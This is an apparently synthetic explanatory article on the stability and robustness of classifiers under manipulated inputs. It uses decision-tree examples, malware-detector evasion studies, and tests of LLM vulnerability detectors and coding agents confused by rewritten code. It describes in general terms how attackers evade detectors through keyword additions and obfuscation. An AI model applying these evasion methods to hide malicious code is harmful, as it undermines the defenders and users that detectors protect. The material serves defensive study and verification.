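# Stability of classifiers under manipulated inputs, from malware detection to fairness

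## What does it mean for a classifier to be stable?

A classifier is stable on an input if it gives the same prediction for every changed version of that input in a specified set. Computer security researchers use the idea to reason about people who alter an input to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In the usual example, a malware detector that flags a malicious program should still flag it after its author rewrites the code without changing what the program does. Later work on fairness adopted the same condition, requiring, for example, that a prediction about a loan applicant stay the same when the applicant's sex is changed.

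### Classifiers, decision trees and evasion attacks

A classifier is a function g that assigns one of a finite set of labels to each input. A spam filter has two labels, spam and legitimate, and a classifier of handwritten digits has ten. Most classifiers work on a feature vector that other software computes from the original object. This vector is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), each recording one measurable property. For a PDF file, the numbers might be counts of how often each keyword occurs.

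Developers obtain g by running a learning algorithm on a training set, a collection of inputs whose correct labels are known. They then estimate the quality of g on a test set of labelled inputs that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly.

Decision trees are the easiest classifiers to follow by hand. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold. An input goes left if the feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. In practice, developers combine many trees into an ensemble that decides by majority vote or by adding scores. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, note that security teams use such ensembles widely, although most robustness research is about neural networks.

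A small decision tree from *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) is enough to illustrate the definitions. It uses two features, x₁ and x₂. The root tests whether x₁ ≤ 10, then the left branch splits at x₂ = 5 and the right branch at x₂ = 8.

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | at most 5 | +1 |
| at most 10 | above 5 | −1 |
| above 10 | at most 8 | +1 |
| above 10 | above 8 | −1 |

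The input (12, 7) goes right at the root because 12 exceeds 10, then left because 7 does not exceed 8, and gets the prediction +1. The input (8, 6) goes left, then right, and gets −1. For example, +1 could mean "malicious" and −1 could mean "benign".

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input at test time to get a wrong prediction, leaving the training data and the model unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes evasion as a deployment-time attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separate from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. The edits can be simple. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimisation. Accuracy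 on an ordinary test set doesn't measure vulnerability to these attacks, because nobody has tampered with the test inputs.

### The manipulation set

Nobody can promise that a prediction will survive every possible change to the input, because changing enough features of a malicious file turns it into a different, harmless file. The first step is therefore to define what the attacker can do. The manipulation set A(x) contains all the changed versions of x for which the classifier must keep its prediction. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines an attacker as this function A, which takes an input and returns a set of inputs. The definition does not include the attacker's knowledge, skill or patience. Any edit the attacker finds produces a member of A(x), so a guarantee for the whole set covers every strategy for searching it.

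Many papers define A(x) by a distance, as all inputs z that lie within some distance k of x. The 2021 paper uses a more flexible recipe that goes feature by feature. Each feature f has a cost c_f and an interval of permitted changes, and the attacker has a budget b. An input z belongs to A(x) if the attacker can reach it as follows:

1. choose a set F of features whose costs add up to at most b;
2. add to each feature in F some number from that feature's interval;
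3. leave all other features as they are.

The standard L₀ and L∞ attackers are special cases. The L₀ attacker can change any k features by any amount, so every feature has cost 1 and an unlimited interval, and the budget is k. It is named after the L₀ distance, which counts the features in which two vectors differ. The L∞ attacker can change all features at once, but each by at most δ, so every feature has cost 1 and the interval [−δ, δ], and the budget is the total number of features. It is named after the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single feature. A feature that no attacker can change has the interval [0, 0].

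The recipe counts every change an attacker makes to a feature within its interval the same, whether large or small. It therefore cannot describe someone whose total change across features is limited, such as a person who may add fifty keywords to a file in any mixture. Describing this limit requires a distance that sums the changes.

### Stability on the example tree

With A(x) in hand the definition takes one line:

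**g is stable on x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x).**

Suppose the attacker can change one feature of the example tree's input by at most 1. In the recipe, both intervals are then [−1, 1], both costs are 1 and the budget is 1. A(x) is a cross centred on x, with a horizontal bar for changes to x₁ and a vertical bar for changes to x₂.

At (12, 7), the horizontal bar of the cross runs from x₁ = 11 to x₁ = 13, so it stays above the root's threshold of 10. The vertical bar runs from x₂ = 6 to x₂ = 8, and an input with x₂ = 8 still goes left. The tree assigns +1 to every point of the cross, so it is just barely stable on (12, 7).

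If the starting point moves up by a half, to (12, 7.5), the classifier is no longer stable there. The prediction is still +1, but the attacker can raise x₂ to 8.5 and get −1. At (10.5, 7), the attacker can instead lower x₁ to 10, which sends the input down the left branch, where 7 is above the threshold of 5 and the prediction is again −1. The input (8, 6) starts out at −1, and lowering x₂ to 5 changes the prediction to +1. This flip also violates stability, even though it goes in the opposite direction, from benign to malicious on the reading above.

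A tree is stable at an input if the attacker cannot reach a leaf with a different label, whatever the input's distance from a threshold. The point (10.5, 4.5) is as close to the root's threshold as (10.5, 7), and an attacker can push it across just as easily, but it lands in a leaf that also predicts +1, because 4.5 is below 5. Raising x₂ instead gets the attacker no further than 5.5, well short of 8, so the tree is stable at this point with this budget. With a budget of 2, the attacker can change both features at once and reach (10, 5.5), where the prediction is −1. Stability depends on both the tree and the attacker, so a claim that a classifier is stable is incomplete unless it specifies A(x).

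The definition used in security also has to cover every input in A(x), because an attacker does not pick edits at random. Testing a classifier with random changes can miss instability. At (12, 7.05), for example, the tree is unstable because raising x₂ by more than 0.95 changes the prediction. But if a tester picks one of the two features at random and shifts it by a random amount between −1 and 1, the prediction flips only about once in 80 tries. A hundred such tries would miss the flip more than a quarter of the time. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) treats this gap in general. It distinguishes probabilistic stability, where a random change is unlikely to alter the prediction, from deterministic instability, where a change that alters it exists and an attacker can construct it. A classifier can have both at once, in which case good results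 under random noise hide the weakness.

### Why robustness adds correctness

If we replace all four leaves of the tree with +1, it predicts +1 for every input. No attacker can change its prediction, whatever A(x) contains, so the tree is perfectly stable. But it is also useless, because it does not distinguish between inputs.

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) observes that if the attacker can move every feature a little, only a constant classifier is stable everywhere. If a classifier uses both labels, a path of small steps connects an input with one label to an input with the other. Somewhere on that path, two neighbouring points get different predictions, so the classifier is unstable at both. The argument fails if the attacker cannot change some features, because a classifier that uses only those features is stable everywhere and need not be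 constant.

Calzavara and colleagues therefore take robustness to be the property that a developer actually wants:

**g is robust on x if g is stable on x and g(x) is the correct label of x.**

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) combines the two conditions into one, requiring g(z) = y for every z in A(x), where y is the correct label of x. This single condition is equivalent to the two if x belongs to A(x), meaning that the attacker can leave x unchanged.

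A tester measures robustness as the share of test inputs on which the classifier is robust. The classifier must be correct on an input to be robust there, so measured robustness cannot exceed accuracy on the same test set. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) names all four combinations of correct or incorrect and stable or unstable. Suppose a test set has five inputs. The example tree classifies (12, 7), (12, 7.5), (10.5, 7) and (8, 6) correctly, but it predicts +1 for (12, 6), whose correct label is −1.

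| | Stable | Not stable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | robustness: 1 of 5 | fragility: 3 of 5 |
| Wrong | vulnerability: 1 of 5 | breakage: 0 of 5 |

Accuracy is the sum of the top row, 0.8, while robustness is only 0.2. Errors can be stable too, as in the bottom left cell, where no permitted change to (12, 6) makes the tree predict the correct label.

The constant classifier does surprisingly well on these five inputs. Three of them have the correct label +1, so a tree that always answers +1 has an accuracy of 0.6. Because its output never changes, its robustness is also 0.6, three times that of the real tree. Requiring robust predictions to be correct does penalise the constant classifier, which fails on every input with the other label, but it can still score higher on a test set where most inputs share one label, so robustness figures need to be reported with accuracy figures.

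An accurate classifier can also be unstable, as Calzavara and colleagues found in experiments on Cod-RNA, a public dataset. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and let the attacker shift one feature by up to 0.07. A standard tree of depth 3 had an accuracy of 0.774 and a robustness of 0.683. At depth 5, accuracy rose to 0.874 but robustness fell to 0.433, so the attacker could overturn about half of the tree's correct predictions. Depth 7 came out in between, at 0.804 and 0.575, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the least robust of the three trees.

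### The prediction and the truth

Stability compares the classifier's prediction on the changed input with its prediction on the original, while robustness in effect compares the new prediction with the correct label of the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) also considers a third comparison, which uses the correct label of the changed input instead, and shows that the three can give significantly different results.

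The example tree shows that a prediction can change without becoming wrong. An attacker who moves (12, 7.5) to (12, 8.5) changes the prediction from +1 to −1. If the true boundary between the classes also runs at x₂ = 8, the new prediction is right. A classifier that was stable on this input would give both points the same label and be wrong about one of them. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the third comparison as the general definition, since it alone guarantees that a successful attack produces an error.

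All three notions agree, however, when the classifier is right about the original input and no change in A(x) alters the correct label. Robustness adds the first condition to stability. Whoever defines the manipulation set A(x) must ensure the second. In malware detection, a principled way to do this is to allow only changes that preserve the program's behaviour. In other fields, authors mostly assume that small changes do not alter the correct label. Comparison with the original's correct label remains the most widely used notion, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), which calls it "constant-in-the-ball". The ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of x.

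Terminology varies across the literature. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020), for example, uses "robust" to mean stable in the sense used here, and "astute" to mean both stable and correct. Learning theorists also call a learning algorithm stable if it produces nearly the same classifier when someone changes a few of its training examples. That is a property of training, whereas stability here concerns how a finished classifier responds to a changed input. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) also separates stability in training from resistance to evasion.

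### Where the definition came from

Attacks on classifiers came before the definition of stability. NIST traces evasion of linear spam filters to work from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient general method of attack, which changes the input along the gradient, the direction in which a small change moves the classifier's score fastest. One group worked on images. The other, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), worked on malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They don't use the term "manipulation set", but their set-up already contains one, since the attacker can alter only test data and must stay within a maximum distance of the original file.

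The detectors classified PDF files by keyword counts. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could raise counts but never lower them. The distance between the original file and the altered one was the number of keywords added. A linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, almost always let the malicious file through after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well without access to the detector's internals, using a stand-in classifier trained on 100 files labeled with the detector's answers.

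Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the search had no gradient to follow and stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, it succeeded much more often, which proved that the networks had been unstable on those inputs all along. A failed attack therefore shows only that one particular search found nothing, and the classifier may still be unstable.

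Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the question round. They did not fix a distance and look for an attack within it; they looked for the nearest input with a different prediction:

**minimise d(x, x′) subject to g(x′) ≠ g(x).**

A classifier g is stable on an input x against all changes of size up to k if the nearest input that g classifies differently lies further away than k. Computing that distance exactly shows whether g is stable on x, but this can take very long for a large ensemble. On a task with handwritten digits, tree ensembles were the least stable of all the models compared, despite competitive accuracy.

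The answer depends on the distance d, which represents the attacker's effort. For the input (10.5, 4.5) on the example tree, the nearest evading input under L₀ is one change away, reached by raising x₂ above 8 and leaving x₁ alone. Under L∞, the nearest evading input changes both features, moving x₁ down to 10 and x₂ to just over 5, for a distance of about 0.5. The same two changes give a distance of about 1 under L₁, which adds them up, and about 0.7 under L₂, the straight-line distance. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which L₀ leads to a few changes of any size and L∞ to small changes spread over all features. They also allow a weighted version of L₀ in which changes to some features carry more weight than others, much like in the recipe above.

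Ranzato and Zanella define stability separately from correctness. They call a classifier stable on a neighbourhood of x when the set of labels it gives across the whole neighbourhood equals the label it gives to x. Their definition also covers ties. In one of their examples, a forest of 100 trees correctly classifies an image as a 7, but after changes of at most one brightness step per pixel, 2 and 7 get equal scores. The forest is therefore unstable there by their definition, even though 7 is still among its answers.

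In 2021, Calzavara and colleagues adopted the pair of definitions, citing Ranzato and Zanella, but replaced the neighbourhood with a general manipulation set A(x), so the changed versions no longer have to be numerically close to x. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the definition with a malware detector. If an attacker replaces a call to a library function in their malware with an equivalent series of instructions, the detector must still classify the program as malware, even though the two versions may have quite different feature vectors.

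## Which changes to a program must a malware detector ignore?

A malware detector should ignore any change that preserves the program's behaviour, such as the replaced function call in the example from Calzavara and colleagues. Turning this into a manipulation set A(x) takes some work, because "the same behaviour" needs a definition and no computer can check it in every case.

### What counts as the same behaviour

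One way to define the changes a detector must ignore is to compare the program's execution traces before and after the change. An execution trace is the sequence of observable events in one run of a program, such as writes to memory and requests to the operating system. Most programs have many possible traces because they can run on different inputs. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) calls a change valid if every trace of the original program has an equivalent trace in the changed program. Two traces are equivalent if they have the same effects in the same order, even if different instructions produce them.

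This condition ensures that the changed program can still do everything the original could, but it allows the program to do more. If someone adds a hidden command that deletes the user's files to a harmless text editor, every old trace survives, so the change is valid by Karbab's formula, even though the correct label has changed from benign to malicious. To rule this out, each trace of the changed program must also have a counterpart in the original. For programs that are already malicious, the original condition is enough, since extra functions don't make malware harmless.

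The definition also depends on which events count as observable. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) mentions two machine instructions that both set a register, a storage slot inside the processor, to zero but can differ in their side effects. They are interchangeable only if no later instruction relies on them. A trace of memory writes and system requests does not record running time, so a program that has become ten times slower still counts as behaving the same.

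### Why A(x) is a list of permitted changes

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. The proof takes any program P that needs no input and sets up two others:

- Q runs P without showing its output and then prints "done".
- R runs forever and prints nothing.

Q prints "done" if P eventually stops and otherwise prints nothing. R never prints anything, so a user sees the same behavior from both only if P never stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether Q and R behave the same could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A real computer has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but checking every possible state of the machine would take far too long.

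This result rules out a general test, but proofs about particular kinds of change are still possible. For example, an engineer can prove once that consistently renaming a local variable never affects what a compiled program does. Researchers therefore start from a list of permitted transformations. A(x) contains every program the attacker can produce from x by applying these transformations one after another.

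Uhm and colleagues sort such transformations into two overlapping groups. Code diversification rearranges a program or swaps in equivalent instructions, adding little or no new code. Code obfuscation deliberately disguises what a program does, often by inserting code that has no effect or complicating the order in which its parts run. Both have legitimate uses, since diversification protects programs against certain attacks and obfuscation protects intellectual property. A detector that flagged every disguised program would therefore raise many false alarms.

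If A(x) is defined by a list of transformations, a guarantee of stability covers only the programs those transformations can produce, and an attacker may know an equivalent program that is not among them. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, conclude from a survey of the field that effective defences often require the defender to know the attacker's manipulation set, which partly explains why such defences are hard to design. Their definition of the set assumes an oracle, a function that always knows whether two files have the same functionality. In practice, malware analysts or automated tools that run the files in an isolated environment serve as the oracle.

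A list is also too broad if one of its transformations sometimes breaks programs. When a change breaks malware so that it no longer does any harm, a detector that changes its verdict is correct. Researchers look for broken programs by testing. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) treats two programs as equivalent, relative to a set of automated tests, if they give the same results on all of them. One differing result proves that the programs differ, but they could match on every test and still behave differently elsewhere, so measured failure rates are uncertain.

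### How programs differ from images

Research on images mostly defines A(x) by a small distance, because people don't notice small changes in pixel brightness. For programs, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. One wrong bit can crash a program, while adding a large block of code that never runs doesn't affect its behaviour. Li and colleagues give an example from Android, where every app must declare the permissions it uses in a manifest file. Deleting one declaration causes an error when the app runs. A(x) can therefore include programs that look very different from x and exclude others that are almost identical to it.

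Another difference is that the attacker changes the program, while the classifier receives only its features. Li and colleagues describe Drebin, an Android malware detector that turns each app into a long vector of zeros and ones. Each position records whether the app contains a certain item, such as the permission to send text messages or a call to a sensitive system function. If p is a program and φ is the feature mapping, the classifier receives x = φ(p). Stability requires the same prediction for φ(p′) as for φ(p), for every permitted version p′ of the program.

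A small change to a program can change its features a lot. Suppose that in the example tree, x₁ is the number of different system functions that a program calls and x₂ is the size of its code in kilobytes. A malicious program with the vector (12, 7) gets the prediction +1, "malicious". Its author replaces two of the calls with equivalent instructions, which lowers x₁ to 10 and adds 0.4 kilobytes of code, so the new vector is (10, 7.4). This vector goes left at the root because x₁ is no longer above 10, then right because 7.4 is above 5, and the tree predicts −1, "benign". The tree was stable on (12, 7) against an attacker who could change one feature by at most 1, but this rewrite changes both features and lowers x₁ by 2.

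The attacker wanted to lower x₁, but the change also raised x₂. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. For example, adding a function call to a program also means adding valid arguments and the libraries the call depends on, which alter the feature vector too. If δ is the intended change and η the side effect, the classifier receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Side effects can help or hinder the attacker. For a malicious program at (12, 4.8), lowering x₁ to 10 would not change the verdict on its own, because 4.8 is below 5. The extra 0.4 kilobytes raise x₂ to 5.2, which changes the verdict to "benign". The same inserted code can have different side effects in different programs, so attackers generally cannot calculate η in advance.

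Attackers have to deal with side effects because they cannot work backwards from a feature vector to a program. In an image, each pixel can be set independently, so an attacker who has calculated pixel values that fool the classifier can save them as a picture. For programs, the feature mapping usually has no inverse, because many programs share the same vector and some vectors belong to no program. For example, no program calls twelve different system functions with zero kilobytes of code, so the vector (12, 0) cannot occur.

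Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about this gap. They start from a set of permitted feature changes that includes every change that real programs can produce. An attacker can fool the classifier with a changed program only if some feature change in this set fools it. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every feature change in the set with an actual program.

The first theorem lets defenders reason about vectors of numbers instead of programs. If a classifier is stable against every feature change in the set, no permitted rewrite of the program can change its prediction. But this check may be too strict, because a classifier that is unstable only on vectors like (12, 0) fails it even though no attacker can exploit the weakness.

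### Which changes are realistic

An equivalent program may still be useless to an attacker, for instance because an analyst would spot it at once. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that a realistic change has to satisfy:

1. Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain kinds of edit, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. Preserved semantics: the changed object must still do what the original did, as judged by a chosen set of tests.
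3. Plausibility: the changed object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any automatic clean-up that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The framework also covers images, where pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, the result should look like a normal picture, and compression may erase a subtle change. Pierazzi and colleagues use it to find weaknesses in earlier attacks. One attack only added entries to the manifests of Android apps. The apps kept working, but a clean-up step could have removed the unused permissions.

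A definition of A(x) for a detector should use the plausibility constraint with care, because it limits attackers only if a person looks at the files. The defender can't count on that when the detector scans millions of files automatically. But the defender does control preprocessing. If the detector strips out unused code before it computes the features, two versions that differ only in unused code get the same vector, so the defender can handle this whole class of changes without modifying the classifier. The stripping will never be perfect, though, because deciding whether a piece of code can ever run is also impossible in general.

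### Stable features and a stable classifier

Li and colleagues divide the requirement between a detector's feature mapping and its classifier. The feature mapping is robust if two files with the same functionality almost always get feature vectors at most a small distance ε apart. They define this property separately for slightly altered and heavily altered files, and call the second version detection robustness. The classifier is robust if it gives the same verdict to any two vectors at most ε apart. If both parts are robust, two files with the same functionality almost always get the same verdict.

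They see the feature mapping as the main challenge. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance a vector can move before the verdict changes, so this half of the problem is manageable. No such formula gives the distance a rewrite of the program can move the vector. In the tree example, the number of system functions called depended on how the program's author chose to write it, and the classifier could not correct for that.

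A detector can be stable without a robust feature mapping if its classifier ignores the features that change. The definition by Li and colleagues is weaker than stability in one respect, because it requires similar vectors only with high probability, whereas stability must hold for every version in A(x).

### One-sided stability

Stability forbids changes of verdict in both directions, but a malware author gains only when "malicious" turns into "benign". One-sided stability forbids only that:

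**if g(x) = malicious, then g(z) = malicious for every z in A(x).**

This matches how Li and colleagues define a basic evasion attack. The attacker starts with a malicious file that the detector flags and looks for a permitted change that makes the detector label it "benign". If the detector is one-sidedly stable on the file, no such change exists. The example tree's flip at (8, 6), from "benign" to "malicious", violates stability but not one-sided stability.

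The weaker condition is often enough because people who write harmless software have no reason to make it look malicious. It also gives the detector's developer more freedom, since the detector may become more suspicious of a file after a change. However, a detector that calls every file malicious also satisfies it, so one-sided stability is useful only if the detector also has a low false positive rate (the share of harmless files it flags).

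When the attacker can undo every permitted change, so that x belongs to A(z) whenever z belongs to A(x), a detector that is one-sidedly stable on all inputs is also fully stable. If it called x benign and a changed version z malicious, the attacker could start from z and go back to x, turning a "malicious" verdict into "benign", which one-sided stability rules out. The two conditions differ when some changes are irreversible, as with the malicious PDF files that Biggio and colleagues studied, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. They also differ when the developer requires one-sided stability only for a collection of known malware.

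Li and colleagues describe availability attacks, in which an attacker tries to make a detector unusable, for instance by causing so many false alarms that nobody trusts it. One-sided stability does not protect against such false alarms. False alarms can also arise without an attacker, because honest developers constantly make changes that preserve a program's behaviour. For example, compiling the same source code with a newer compiler can produce quite different machine code.

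### How often detectors fail

Uhm and colleagues measured how robust models for binary code similarity detection are to changes that preserve a program's behaviour. Such a model compares two pieces of machine code to determine whether they do the same thing, which helps analysts recognise known malware or known bugs in a new file. They took 620 compiled versions of ordinary programs, with about 227,000 functions in total, and applied eight kinds of transformation to produce 9,565 variants. They then tested how well six models matched the functions in the variants with the originals.

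The table shows recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises, for two kinds of change. In-place rewriting replaces or rearranges individual instructions, while block reordering moves whole blocks of code elsewhere in the file. The starting values differ slightly because the two tests used slightly different sets of programs.

| Model | In-place rewriting: before | after | Block reordering: before | after |
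|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.943 | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.907 |
| Gemini (not Google's) | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.905 | 0.857 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.819 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| SAFE | 0.782 | 0.509 | 0.762 | 0.695 |
| Trex | 0.905 | 0.831 | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| BinShot | 0.953 | 0.271 | 0.972 | 0.036 |

BinShot had the highest recall on unchanged code in both tests and by far the lowest afterwards. It uses a function's instructions but not the connections between its blocks. Genius and Gemini use a graph of these connections, which stays the same when the blocks are moved. When the researchers restructured the connections themselves, Genius fell from 0.952 to 0.279 and Gemini from 0.905 to 0.294, while BinShot held up comparatively well. Each model was stable against changes that did not affect its features, which supports Li and colleagues' emphasis on the feature mapping.

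The researchers also caused the opposite error, making BinShot classify two unrelated functions as similar, by adding instructions that never run. Adding at most 20 instructions worked in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on which function they tried to imitate, and adding at most 100 worked in about 99% or more. In a detector that compares files with known malware, such errors would be false alarms, which one-sided stability permits.

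These are research models for comparing code, not commercial malware detectors, and the programs were harmless. Uhm and colleagues also did not formally verify that every variant behaves like its original, but the drops are so large that a few broken variants could hardly account for them.

Tests on malicious software packages, which attackers upload to public collections like PyPI where programmers download ready-made Python code, gave similar results. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports that obfuscating the packages lowered the accuracy of detectors based on machine learning by 7 to 23 percentage points. A major cause was that the obfuscation gave variables and functions random names. This raised one of the detectors' features, a measure of randomness, from 2.8 to 4.9, far outside the range they had learned, although the malicious function calls were still there.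 A new detector that works from descriptions of what the code does lost only 2.5 points. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) made another detector up to 2.5 times more robust by including altered packages in its training.

One older tool, which applies fixed rules, flagged far more packages after obfuscation, including harmless ones. This raised its accuracy by 26 points, but it also raised its false positive rate from 11% to 55%.

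### Malware that every antivirus product missed

Tests with artificial changes don't show how well detectors handle the files attackers really use. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this with a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files, part of a dataset of more than 3.2 million files. The files were scanned by VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. None of the products detected the challenge files at first, but at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each of them.

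Joyce and colleagues trained a standard tree ensemble on features of the other files and tested it on the challenge set. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and is 1 for a perfect detector. The ensemble scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set, but only 0.572 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware. Detectors trained on a single file type did better in some cases. The one for Microsoft .NET files scored 0.854, but the one for Android apps scored only 0.237.

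Part of this drop arises because half of the files in the ordinary test set are malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge test, and precision tends to fall when malicious files are rare. Another experiment in the same paper helps to separate this effect from the difficulty of the challenge files. It mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from families that were absent from the training data, so malware was even rarer. The ensemble still scored 0.899, so the challenge files must themselves be harder to detect.

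A measure that doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless to malicious files confirms this. The chance that the ensemble rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one was 0.3% on the ordinary test set and 4.6% on the challenge set.

The challenge set doesn't measure stability directly, because it contains no original versions to compare its files with. Some of the files may be disguised copies of known malware, and others may be new programs. Stability would help only with the disguised copies, and only if the detector recognised the originals.

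### Language models that judge code

Language models that look for security flaws in source code must also ignore such changes, since renaming a variable neither adds nor removes a flaw. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which performance fell after researchers renamed variables, reordered code or changed its formatting. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models did worse on equivalent code, but UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. A model's accuracy on unchanged code is a poor guide to its robustness, as *SoK* (2025) found little correlation between the two.

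The errors go in both directions. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that obfuscation sometimes hid flaws from the models and sometimes helped the models find them. The same was true of coding agents, which can examine a program in several steps, although they found more flaws overall. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, studied models that grade whether a program is correct. Names, comments and formatting swayed every model they tested, raising some grades and lowering others. Asking the models to write test cases before grading did not solve the problem.

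Much stronger models still have this weakness. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested agents built on seven recent models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol. Each agent had to find a flaw in a program and produce an input that crashes the program. This reverses the roles in malware detection, because the agent is the attacker and the program's owner hopes that rewriting the code will slow the agent down.

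The researchers collected 21 common kinds of edit from the public histories of software projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had another model apply them. To check that behaviour stayed the same, they ran each project's own tests and replayed inputs from 48 hours of automated testing on the original program. They confirmed that the flaw was still there. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the edited and original programs are equivalent.

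On average, the agents' success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the rewritten code. Cruder changes of the kind earlier studies used, such as renaming and reformatting, lowered it only to 26.9%. Two versions of code from a real project differed only in that two function calls had ended up in separate files, and the agent found the flaw in only one of them.

Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a single failure after a change doesn't prove that the change caused it. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, up to nine times per task on the original code and on versions with the six most damaging edits. The gap in success rates stayed between 33 and 35 percentage points however many runs they averaged. More computing time helped only a little, and success on the rewritten code levelled off at about 42%, compared with 63% on the original.

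The researchers also let the agent clean up the code before searching it, and told it which kind of change they had made. This raised its success rate by 26 points for the crude changes but by only 3.5 points for the natural ones.

Part of the drop may come from how the tasks were chosen. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, so the originals may have been unusually easy versions for it. Success also fell when they applied four of the edits in reverse, for example by copying shared code back to the places that use it, which is a hint of this effect. If one way of writing the code were harder for the agent, the reverse edit should have helped.

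## How is stability proved for one input?

The experiments in the previous section measured how often particular changes fool a detector. A proof that a classifier is stable on an input x must show that none of the changes in A(x), including those nobody has tried, alters the classification.

Failed attacks cannot prove that a classifier is stable for an input x, as the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested showed. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) describes the difference between an attack and a proof in terms of r, the size of the smallest change to x that alters the prediction. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on r, whereas a proof of stability against all changes up to size k must show that r is greater than k.

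Checking the members of A(x) one by one is infeasible. If an attacker can make each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit one step brighter or darker, or leave it alone, A(x) has 3⁷⁸⁴ members, or about 10³⁷⁴. If the features are real numbers, it has infinitely many. Verifiers therefore work with whole sets of inputs at once. Decision trees suit this approach because a tree has finitely many leaves and gives the same prediction to all inputs that reach the same leaf.

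### Following a box through one tree

A box is a set of inputs described by one interval per feature. The L∞ attacker, who can change every feature by up to δ, has a manipulation set of exactly this shape. For a single tree, a verifier can push the whole box down the branches:

1. Start at the root with the box A(x).
2. At a node that tests whether x_f ≤ v, cut the box at v. Send the lower part left and the upper part right, and drop any part that is empty.
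3. Collect the labels of all the leaves that some part of the box reaches.

The tree is stable on x if all these labels are the same.

Suppose the attacker can change both features of the example tree's input by up to 1. Around (12, 7), the box is [11, 13] × [6, 8]. All of it goes right at the root, because x₁ is above 10, and then left, because x₂ is at most 8. The only label is +1, which proves stability. Around (10.5, 4.5), the box is [9.5, 11.5] × [3.5, 5.5], and the tree cuts it up:

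| Leaf | Part of the box that reaches it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 | [9.5, 10] × [3.5, 5] | +1 |
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | [9.5, 10] × (5, 5.5] | −1 |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | (10, 11.5] × [3.5, 5.5] | +1 |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ > 8 | none | −1 |

Both labels occur, so the tree is unstable. Every point in the second row, such as (10, 5.5), is a successful attack.

The method needs more care when A(x) is not a box. An attacker who can change either feature by up to 1, but not both, has a cross-shaped manipulation set, and the tree is stable at (10.5, 4.5) against this attacker. A verifier that wraps the cross in a box would still find the −1 leaf and fail to prove stability. Such a verifier is sound, because it never certifies an unstable prediction, but incomplete, because it misses some stable ones.

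In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues avoid this loss for attackers limited by a distance. For each leaf with a different label, they compute the smallest change that moves x into the leaf's region, then compare its size with k. At (10.5, 4.5), reaching the nearer of the two −1 leaves requires changing both features, and reaching the other requires raising x₂ by more than 3.5, so the attacker with the cross can reach neither. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

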